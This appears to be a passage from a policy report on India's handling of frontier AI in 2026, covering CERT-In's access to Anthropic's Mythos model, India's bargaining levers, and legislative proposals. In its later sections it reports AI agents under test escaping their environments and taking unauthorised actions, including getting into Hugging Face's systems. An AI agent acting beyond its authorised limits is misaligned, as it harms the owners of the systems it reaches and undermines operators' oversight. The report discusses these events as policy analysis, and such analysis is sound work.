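Krishnan said in July that talks on access were continuing, and cited US export controls as an obstacle. The controls on Mythos 5 had ended two weeks earlier. He may have meant that India still needed US approval in practice, whatever the formal rules.

On 3 November, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, IT ministry sources confirmed that CERT-In had access to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). It is less clear whether the handful of Indian organisations that reportedly joined in June kept their access. They may have had it all along, since Krishnan was speaking for the government, or the June order may have interrupted it.

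CERT-In has used Mythos sparingly, and ministry sources said the process would be slow because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that the agency is running small experiments on limited data because the model runs on other companies' servers and CERT-In doesn't want to expose sensitive government data to a system it can't control.

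This is a reasonable fear. To find the flaws in Aadhaar, Mythos has to read Aadhaar's code, and its answers would amount to a list of ways to break in. The Indian Express also cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had engineers inside the US National Security Agency, helping it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. No security agency would want to depend on Anthropic to keep its code private, though nothing suggests that Anthropic would pass on what CERT-In uploaded.

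Krishnan answered in July that India needed to run such models "on-premises" for its most sensitive code. Anthropic would have to put a copy of the model's weights in an Indian government building and trust India to protect them from theft. India does not appear to have obtained this arrangement. Without it, CERT-In's use of Mythos is most limited on the systems that most need checking.

### Access instead of limits

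Indian officials wanted to protect Indian systems from Mythos and to use the model themselves. They apparently did not ask Anthropic to delay its next model, to tighten its security after the unauthorised access, or to show India its test results.

There is a good defence of this. Anthropic had already declined to release Mythos Preview to the public, so a demand for restraint might have seemed pointless. The model already existed, other developers would soon have similar ones, and repairing Indian software was the quickest way to reduce the danger. In April, warning the banks was more urgent than drafting demands to Anthropic. CERT-In and the financial regulators had the staff and legal authority to start at once, while the safety institute had no director.

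But access to one model gives India little warning about the next. Mythos 5 appeared about two months after Mythos Preview, long before CERT-In had access to either. India's approach also depended on the danger being one that CERT-In and the RBI already handle. If Anthropic had announced a model exceptionally good at designing biological viruses, telling banks to install security updates would not have helped, and giving an Indian agency a copy might have made things worse.

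Asking for access also weakened India's position on other issues, because a government that badly wants a product is poorly placed to set conditions for its maker. The Indian Express argued in its April editorial that India should have a say in how the world regulates such models because it is one of their biggest markets and supplies much of the data they need. Whether India can realistically get that say depends on what it could offer or withhold.

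### Users and revenue

India's most obvious source of bargaining power is its number of users. OpenAI says India is ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, with perhaps 200 million. Anthropic said in February that India was Claude's second-largest market. The government could threaten to block either service, and its 2020 ban of TikTok would make the threat believable.

OpenAI's income from India is much smaller than its number of users there suggests. OpenAI launched a cheap subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 at Rs 399 a month, and began offering Indians a free year that November. If one in 20 of 200 million users paid the monthly price, OpenAI would earn about Rs 4,800 crore a year, or roughly $480 million. The one in 20 is a guess, and OpenAI does not appear to publish its Indian revenue. A company would try hard to keep that income, and harder to keep the users, who it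 hopes will pay more later, but it probably wouldn't let India decide when it could launch a model worldwide.

Blocking would also hurt India. Students and small businesses would lose a tool they use every week. If the government had blocked Anthropic's services in May, Infosys and TCS would have lost the model they were using to repair banking and government software. The block would not have made anyone safer from Mythos, which was never on sale to the Indian public.

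A smaller threat can work if the demand is specific. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later with clearer privacy notices, age checks, and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Italy has far fewer people than India, but the authority had a law to enforce, and OpenAI could meet its demands by changing the product.

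India has had some success of this kind. Google responded within days to the complaint about Gemini in 2024, and 13 companies promised at the Delhi summit to test their systems in more languages. That promise is probably the closest India has come to winning a safety concession, and it doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. A demand similar in scale to Italy's might be for a summary of each new model's cyber tests before it goes on sale in India.

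### Data centres

India has more to offer as a place to build. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment around the February summit. Google had already said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam.

Computers in India are also subject to Indian law. CERT-In could demand logs from an Indian data centre, and a court could seize the equipment, so the government would gain some power over a developer that ran its models there. However, most of the investment comes from cloud companies. That gives India direct leverage over Google, which also trains frontier models, but only indirect leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which could rent computers elsewhere.

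The government has so far used data centres to attract investment. In the February 2026 budget, Sitharaman offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served customers around the world from Indian data centres. They had to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, but she attached no condition about AI safety. She could have asked them to tell CERT-In about any very large training run in those data centres, or any AI agent that escaped its limits.

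India would find it hard to add such conditions now without seeming to break a promise. Companies could take new projects to Malaysia or the Gulf, and India would lose jobs and computing power that its own start-ups need. The government could still attach conditions to future benefits, such as land or cheap electricity, and a duty to report serious incidents would cost a company far less than building somewhere else. The chips themselves give India less leverage, because India imports them and the American government can restrict their export.

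### Public procurement

The government can also decide what its departments buy. It did this in January 2025, when the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek on office computers, because confidential documents might leak. The ministry did not ask the developers for anything in return.

There seems to be no published total for what Indian governments spend on frontier models. Their direct spending may be small, but they have large indirect influence through their contractors. Infosys runs India's goods and services tax system, and TCS runs the passport system. A rule for such contractors would affect any developer whose model they use. CERT-In's blueprint already recommends that organisations assess their AI suppliers and put security controls in their contracts. A ministry could build on this with a purchasing condition that bars departments and contractors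 from using a frontier model in an important system unless the developer shows CERT-In what its own testers found.

This is probably the easiest lever to use. It needs no new law, it doesn't affect ordinary users, and a developer that refuses loses contracts to a rival that agrees. But the threat is credible only when a rival exists. Several developers offer models that can do everyday office work, but in April none had an equal to the abilities that made Mythos valuable, and India was the one asking to become a customer.

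### Domestic models

A country with its own frontier models could refuse a bad offer. The entire IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of about $1 billion, which is very little for building such models. The models it funds may soon replace foreign ones for tasks like translating government forms or answering farmers' questions, and each such use would reduce the harm to India if a foreign service were blocked.

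They offered no alternative in the Mythos episode. Infosys and TCS used another Anthropic model when they could not get Mythos. Krishnan did not name the models in CERT-In's sandbox, so some may have been Indian, but he did not claim that any were.

Models with public weights are a more practical fallback. CERT-In could run one on its own computers, which would solve the confidentiality problem, and no foreign government could switch it off. This would make India less dependent on Anthropic, but it wouldn't make Anthropic more careful. The fallback also depends on someone publishing a model that is good at hacking, which criminals could then download too.

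### Pax Silica and the American government

Because Anthropic referred India to Washington, diplomacy may matter more than commercial leverage. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chips and minerals. It can offer the United States many engineers and a big market outside China's influence. It could also slow its cooperation if it felt badly treated, but doing so would put at risk the imported chips that its own AI plans depend on.

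India's membership in the alliance did not protect it in June, because the American order applied to all foreign nationals, with no exception for members. India's diplomatic efforts may have helped CERT-In get access by November, but neither government has said what settled the matter or whether India gave anything in exchange. India obtained the use of a model, but no known promise about how Anthropic would develop the next one.

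The American government now has information that India needs. President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give American authorities early access to advanced models, according to The AZB, and Anthropic has agreed to report malicious activity. Through its existing partnership with the United States, India could ask for a warning whenever such a report concerns an Indian target, and for a short summary of what American testers found before a model goes on sale in India. The warnings should be easy to grant, since American banks have offices and suppliers in India. The summaries would be harder to get, because an intelligence agency that uses these models for its own attacks may not want other countries to know exactly what the models can do.

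## August to December 2026: escaped AI agents and proposals for India

In the summer of 2026, while the Indian government was still waiting for Mythos, AI agents under test at several companies reached computer systems outside their test environments. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported cases. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

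In India, these events prompted proposals from lawyers, researchers and people in the industry. Ministers promised a law, but by 4 December they had published neither a bill nor the consultation paper that was meant to come first.

### No known Indian victim

Public accounts of the incidents name no Indian victim. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*, from 28 October, covers the main cases without mentioning an Indian system. This is weak evidence that no Indian system was affected, because NDTV also doesn't say whose systems Anthropic's models reached. An Indian organisation that found an intruder on its servers would have to tell CERT-In, but the public might never hear of it.

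According to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), Indian developers who use Hugging Face may have been affected indirectly, because the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure after OpenAI's agents got into its systems.

### How the government responded

The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, spoke most directly about loss of control. At a financial technology conference in September, she called for guardrails and human oversight, citing cyberattacks, misinformation and the risk that AI would become misaligned with human goals, according to Hindustan Times' *The door is open*. Free Press Journal reports that she called AI a double-edged sword. Neither article mentions any new duty for developers.

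The government appears not to have answered a question in Parliament about the incidents themselves. On 29 July, it said that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on its service and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* reported that, a week earlier, an official had said all frontier developers were generally understood to be intermediaries. So the government has still not settled whether OpenAI has an intermediary's duties.

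MeitY's move towards a law began before the incidents became public. In March, a parliamentary committee recommended exploring comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, while the ministry maintained that existing laws were enough (Hindustan Times, *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*). By June, Business Standard was reporting work on a "proposed AI law". In early July, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges of AI but that changing risks might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). News of the attack on Hugging Face came later that month and may have strengthened the government's resolve.

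On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that "a decision has been made" on how to regulate AI and promised the consultation paper for November, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. The paper did not come out that month.

Reports disagree about how far officials have got. In mid-November, sources told NDTV Profit that a draft law was in its final stages and that the public might have 60 days to comment. They said the government was considering legislation in Parliament's Budget Session, which usually runs from late January to early April. Eight days later, officials told NDTV that the consultation paper was still in internal vetting. It would then go to other ministries and the public, and drafting would follow. If the ministry published the paper in mid-December, a 60-day consultation would end in mid-February, so a bill in that session would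 be realistic only if officials had already written most of it.

The only AI bill in Parliament seems to be one that an individual member presented in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Moving Towards Responsible And Ethical Use Of AI*, the bill defines AI very broadly and provides for an Ethics Committee that would recommend guidelines and monitor compliance. It mainly covers surveillance, bias and automated decisions. The bill is unlikely to become law, since Parliament last passed a private member's bill in 1970.

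### India's position on slowing down

The Indian government has not clearly supported or opposed a slower pace for frontier AI. Shinde reports that in September it maintained that India had no reason to slow its own efforts, because they focus on applications and models suited to people's needs. That position covers Indian products and does not address whether OpenAI should train its next model more slowly.

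On 23 October, Vaishnaw said that safety had to moderate the race towards innovation and that any initiative should be "globally aligned". He suggested the nuclear industry, where countries agreed on common principles, as a model (Hindustan Times). That is an awkward precedent for India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers it unfair to recognise only five countries as nuclear powers. An AI agreement that let today's frontier developers keep their lead could provoke the same complaint.

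India would lose less from a slowdown than the United States would, because no Indian company trains frontier models. A slowdown would also give banks more time to repair old software. But Indian businesses would wait longer for better tools, and supporting a slowdown would be hard to reconcile with India's February pledge to the United States to put growth ahead of restriction.

India would also have little part in Amodei's version, in which frontier companies in democracies agree on common standards, because it is a democracy but has no frontier company. Britain has offered India another way to take part. On a visit to India on 3 December, Narayan said that the two countries could lead on technical standards for keeping AI under human control, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. This is the British account, and Narayan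 announced no joint testing of frontier models.

### Who should test the models

Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines, so his September article with Jayat Joshi carries particular weight. They argue that the debate over whether the agents "went rogue" or merely did what training had rewarded is too narrow. They ask why a developer was running so many capable agents in an environment that couldn't contain them, and look for the answer in the economics of an industry that raised its capital on the promise of artificial general intelligence. They also note that OpenAI took about two months, and needed Hugging Face's disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

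For India, they propose independent checks on AI systems, tiered access and mandatory incident reporting. They consider the Guidelines thoughtful but say India still needs "experts whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". The Guidelines left that job mostly to a safety institute that is not yet operating.

In his Hindustan Times article, the policy researcher Rudra Chaudhuri argues that the institute should fill the same gap. He expects frontier companies to set their own standards, with the approval of the leading foreign institutes, and fears that India will be unable to check either the standards or the models. He compares the institute's importance to that of India's atomic energy commission and space agency, and wants a scientist of similar standing to run it. The government needs no new law for this, but the institute would need a developer's consent to test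 anything before release.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs a company called TalentiFi-X, has a more specific request. He told Shinde that India lacks the people and laboratories to reproduce failures like the one at Hugging Face, using models that Indian banks and ministries already buy. Testers could see whether such a model stays within its instructions when it works for hours on a simulated bank network. This would be very useful to the bank, but it would reveal much less about an unreleased model on its developer's own computers, where OpenAI's agents were.

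Testing agents is risky. NDTV reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real targets in trials by Britain's institute. An Indian institute would therefore need secure computers and constant monitoring before it ran similar trials, and its small budget might not cover these safeguards.

In July, the government's AI committees suggested setting up the institute faster so that it could help India get access to models such as Mythos, according to Business Standard. Arranging access for Indian users is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe.

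The institute has at least one willing partner. On 3 December, Anthropic announced a small Indian laboratory to apply its existing models to public services and cyber defence, and said it looked forward to working with the institute once it was operational (Business Standard's *Anthropic to set up applied frontier AI lab in India*). MeitY could reply by naming two or three testers and asking for them to test the company's next model before its launch.

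### What agents may do, and who may use them

Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer, told Free Press Journal that India should regulate "what AI can autonomously do" as well as the content it generates. India's rules for online platforms mostly cover content, such as deepfakes and unlawful posts, but an agent could also cause harm without publishing anything, for example by deleting a hospital's records.

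Mali recommends six measures:

- mandatory evaluation of frontier models
- risk classes for AI agents
- human override and a "kill switch"
- compulsory incident reporting
- rules dividing liability between developers and the businesses that deploy their models
- mandatory insurance for high-risk autonomous systems

His example is Singapore's non-binding 2026 framework for agents. It recommends assessing an agent's risks before deployment, limiting its access to tools and data, and deciding in advance when a person must approve an action. In one government project, coding agents at first worked only for internal staff, on low-risk systems and without external tools. An Indian bank could similarly let an agent only read accounts for a month before allowing it to move money.

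These limits suit organisations that use agents, and regulators could write them into rules for their own industries. They would also suit a developer's training runs, but no Indian regulator supervises those. A kill switch also works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI was slow to grasp what its agents had done. Insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect high-risk systems. It would work for a damaged warehouse or a failed payment system, but no insurer could cover the losses from a pandemic.

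Tiered access limits the user rather than the agent. A developer might let anyone use a model to repair their own code but allow only vetted security teams to use it to search large networks for flaws. Officials are considering similar restrictions for the new law, including limits on particular functions and users, according to NDTV.

Anthropic already tiered access to Mythos this way, and Indian banks were in the lower tier. An Indian rule could keep dangerous functions away from unvetted users in India, but it couldn't force an American company to admit Indian defenders to the top tier. It would also do nothing about an agent that escapes before the developer has any customers.

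### Reports, vetting and delay

Ravindran and Joshi, Mali, and the officials drafting the law all include incident reporting among their proposals. CERT-In's six-hour rule covers only cybersecurity, and its legal force is doubtful when an incident happens entirely abroad. A new duty could require any developer with Indian customers to report serious incidents wherever they occur, including escapes during training. OpenAI was confused for two months, so a single early report would probably have been wrong. This suggests that developers should report in stages, with a short warning at once and a full account later.

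The officials' other options include defining frontier models by computing power, capability or both; testing in a sandbox; and "a vetting process before it rolls out", as one told NDTV. They might also require human approval for an agent's sensitive actions and a way to stop the agent. These options are much closer to frontier regulation than the March 2024 permission clause was. However, the officials spoke anonymously about subjects for discussion, and the published paper could omit any of these options.

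Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, wants a regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay an unsafe release. Low-risk applications would stay under voluntary standards. None of the other proposals Shinde reports would give an Indian authority more power over a launch. The regulator could still delay a launch only in India, and it would need the staff that the safety institute has yet to hire.

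### Proposals that depend on other countries

Nanya Sudhir, a former United Nations economist who wrote the September article in Hindustan Times, sees three openings for Indian legislation:

- BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had just adopted a declaration in New Delhi that Sudhir reads as rejecting the weaponisation of AI. She wants India to use the group to promote rules for data and agents, training in AI evaluation, and audits of AI in use.
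- In financial technology, India could set an early example by regulating payments that AI agents make.
- In data governance, strict enforcement of the data protection law, with similar protection for the Aadhaar identity system, would leave less for an attacker's agent to steal.

The last two would reduce the damage an agent could do in India, and regulators could start on both under existing powers. None of the three would require a frontier developer to test a model. BRICS might give India some influence over Chinese developers, but the United States is not a member.

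Sudhir also proposes reviewing the rules every six months, because AI improves faster than parliaments legislate. Narayan told the British Parliament that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 28-fold (2^(24/5)) during a two-year legislative process. India's Parliament would struggle to amend a statute twice a year, but it could let a regulator update the thresholds.

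The first priority in Desai's (2026) *Four priorities for India's AI policy* is for India to promote and join a negotiated international consensus on keeping AI systems under control. India could open talks without legislation, but would need it to bind companies to the result. The countries where frontier developers are based would also have to agree.

Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the software industry's association, Nasscom, suggests that India start with its own safety accords. He was responding to a voluntary agreement of 29 September in which six American companies promised the White House that they would each have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. He also wants safety rules to become stricter as systems grow more powerful, according to a news agency report in Malayalam published by ETV Bharat (2026). An Indian accord could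 begin by asking the same companies to share their auditors' findings with the Indian government.

### The case for keeping the present course

Other specialists think India is right to keep relying on sector regulators and existing laws, at least for now. Not all of them reject binding rules. They disagree with Mali and Padmanabhuni mainly over whether India should regulate the models themselves, and how soon.

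Kazim Rizvi, who founded the think tank The Dialogue, told NDTV that India should take its time because regulators are already responding to the risks they see. SEBI recently required investment advisers to tell clients how far they use AI, and the adviser remains responsible for the decision. Rizvi argues that this approach leaves start-ups room to experiment and gives people a clear way to seek redress. He wants new measures as soon as possible where regulators find gaps through experience.

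Developments over the past year support his view. Mint lists a working group on AI at the insurance regulator and a health ministry platform for benchmarking medical AI, in addition to the measures in banking and securities. TRAI's draft for telecom companies, written without an AI statute, is stricter than most voluntary codes. Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026) explains that companies would need a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of every AI system, and assessments before they deploy or change one.

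The second reason is the cost of a blanket law, which would fall mainly on start-ups and on multinationals' Indian offices, because they build on models they didn't train. Mangalwedhe calls India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He would keep rules for models voluntary but set binding rules for their use in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India.

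Supporters of Indian industry also have a lot of growth to protect. Vidhi Udayshankar of the law firm Ikigai Law told NDTV that widespread adoption has driven India's progress so far and that the country is now building its own models and computing capacity. Government projections of what AI could add to the economy by 2035 range from about $967 billion to $1.7 trillion. The wide range shows how rough these projections are, but even the lower figure would make a minister wary of discouraging investment. Vaishnaw has criticised what he sees as the European habit of trying to "swat" each innovation early.

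Officials also have to spend time on present harms. The consultation will probably cover deepfakes, financial fraud and psychological harm, and the government's AI committees have suggested that regulation should begin with finance and public services. Police who can't keep up with fake investment advertisements have good reason to want help with those first. Defenders of the current approach could add that an Indian statute would probably not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests that Indian authorities had no practical way to supervise.

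Cost is a strong argument against a blanket law but a weak one against a law with a high threshold. A high-threshold law would also partly satisfy Ganesh Gopalan, chief executive of the Indian developer Gnani.ai, who told the news agency that global companies should follow the same rules as Indian ones. The law would set the same rule for everyone, but for now only the largest developers would have to do anything.

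Mangalwedhe's triggers are harder to defend, because a foreign model could cause systemic harm in India long before an Indian laboratory trained anything comparable. His advice on sequence is better. He thinks "law should follow a body that can actually test", and the 2024 approval rule failed partly because nobody could say what a company had to prove, which is a good reason not to start with licences. Receiving incident reports and test summaries takes fewer experts than licensing, and would help the government learn which experts to hire.

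### What could start under present law

The table applies the report's five questions to the main proposals and to the present course.

| Proposal | Singles out powerful models? | Tests before release? | Outside testers? | Incident reports? | Power to halt? | Possible under present law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, tiered access, mandatory reporting | If the tiers follow capability | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
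| Working safety institute | No | With the developer's consent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mali's six measures | Yes | Probably | Not specified | Yes | Yes, by kill switch | Partly |
| Regulator that can delay releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | It could investigate | Yes | No |
| Officials' options for a law | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | For agents | No |
| Sudhir's three openings | No | No | Audits of AI in use | No | No | Mostly |
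| Indian safety accord | If frontier developers sign | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised | No | Yes |
| Global agreement | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Talks only |
| Present course | No | By some sectors, for their own uses | Mostly voluntary | For cybersecurity | Blocking a service | Yes |

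CERT-In could begin by asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents reached any systems in India, which is unclear from public accounts. Its power to demand information is strongest when an Indian computer is involved. The RBI and other regulators could limit what agents may do inside the companies they supervise, and ministries could require test results before buying a model. The safety institute could test models already on sale once it had staff and a secure place to work.

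India would need an Act of Parliament to create a general duty to evaluate frontier models, report incidents outside cybersecurity or delay a release. Officials agree, telling NDTV that the United States had used executive powers in the absence of legislation, but that "the Indian system does not allow that". They are right about India, though the comparison is inexact because American export controls also rest on a statute.
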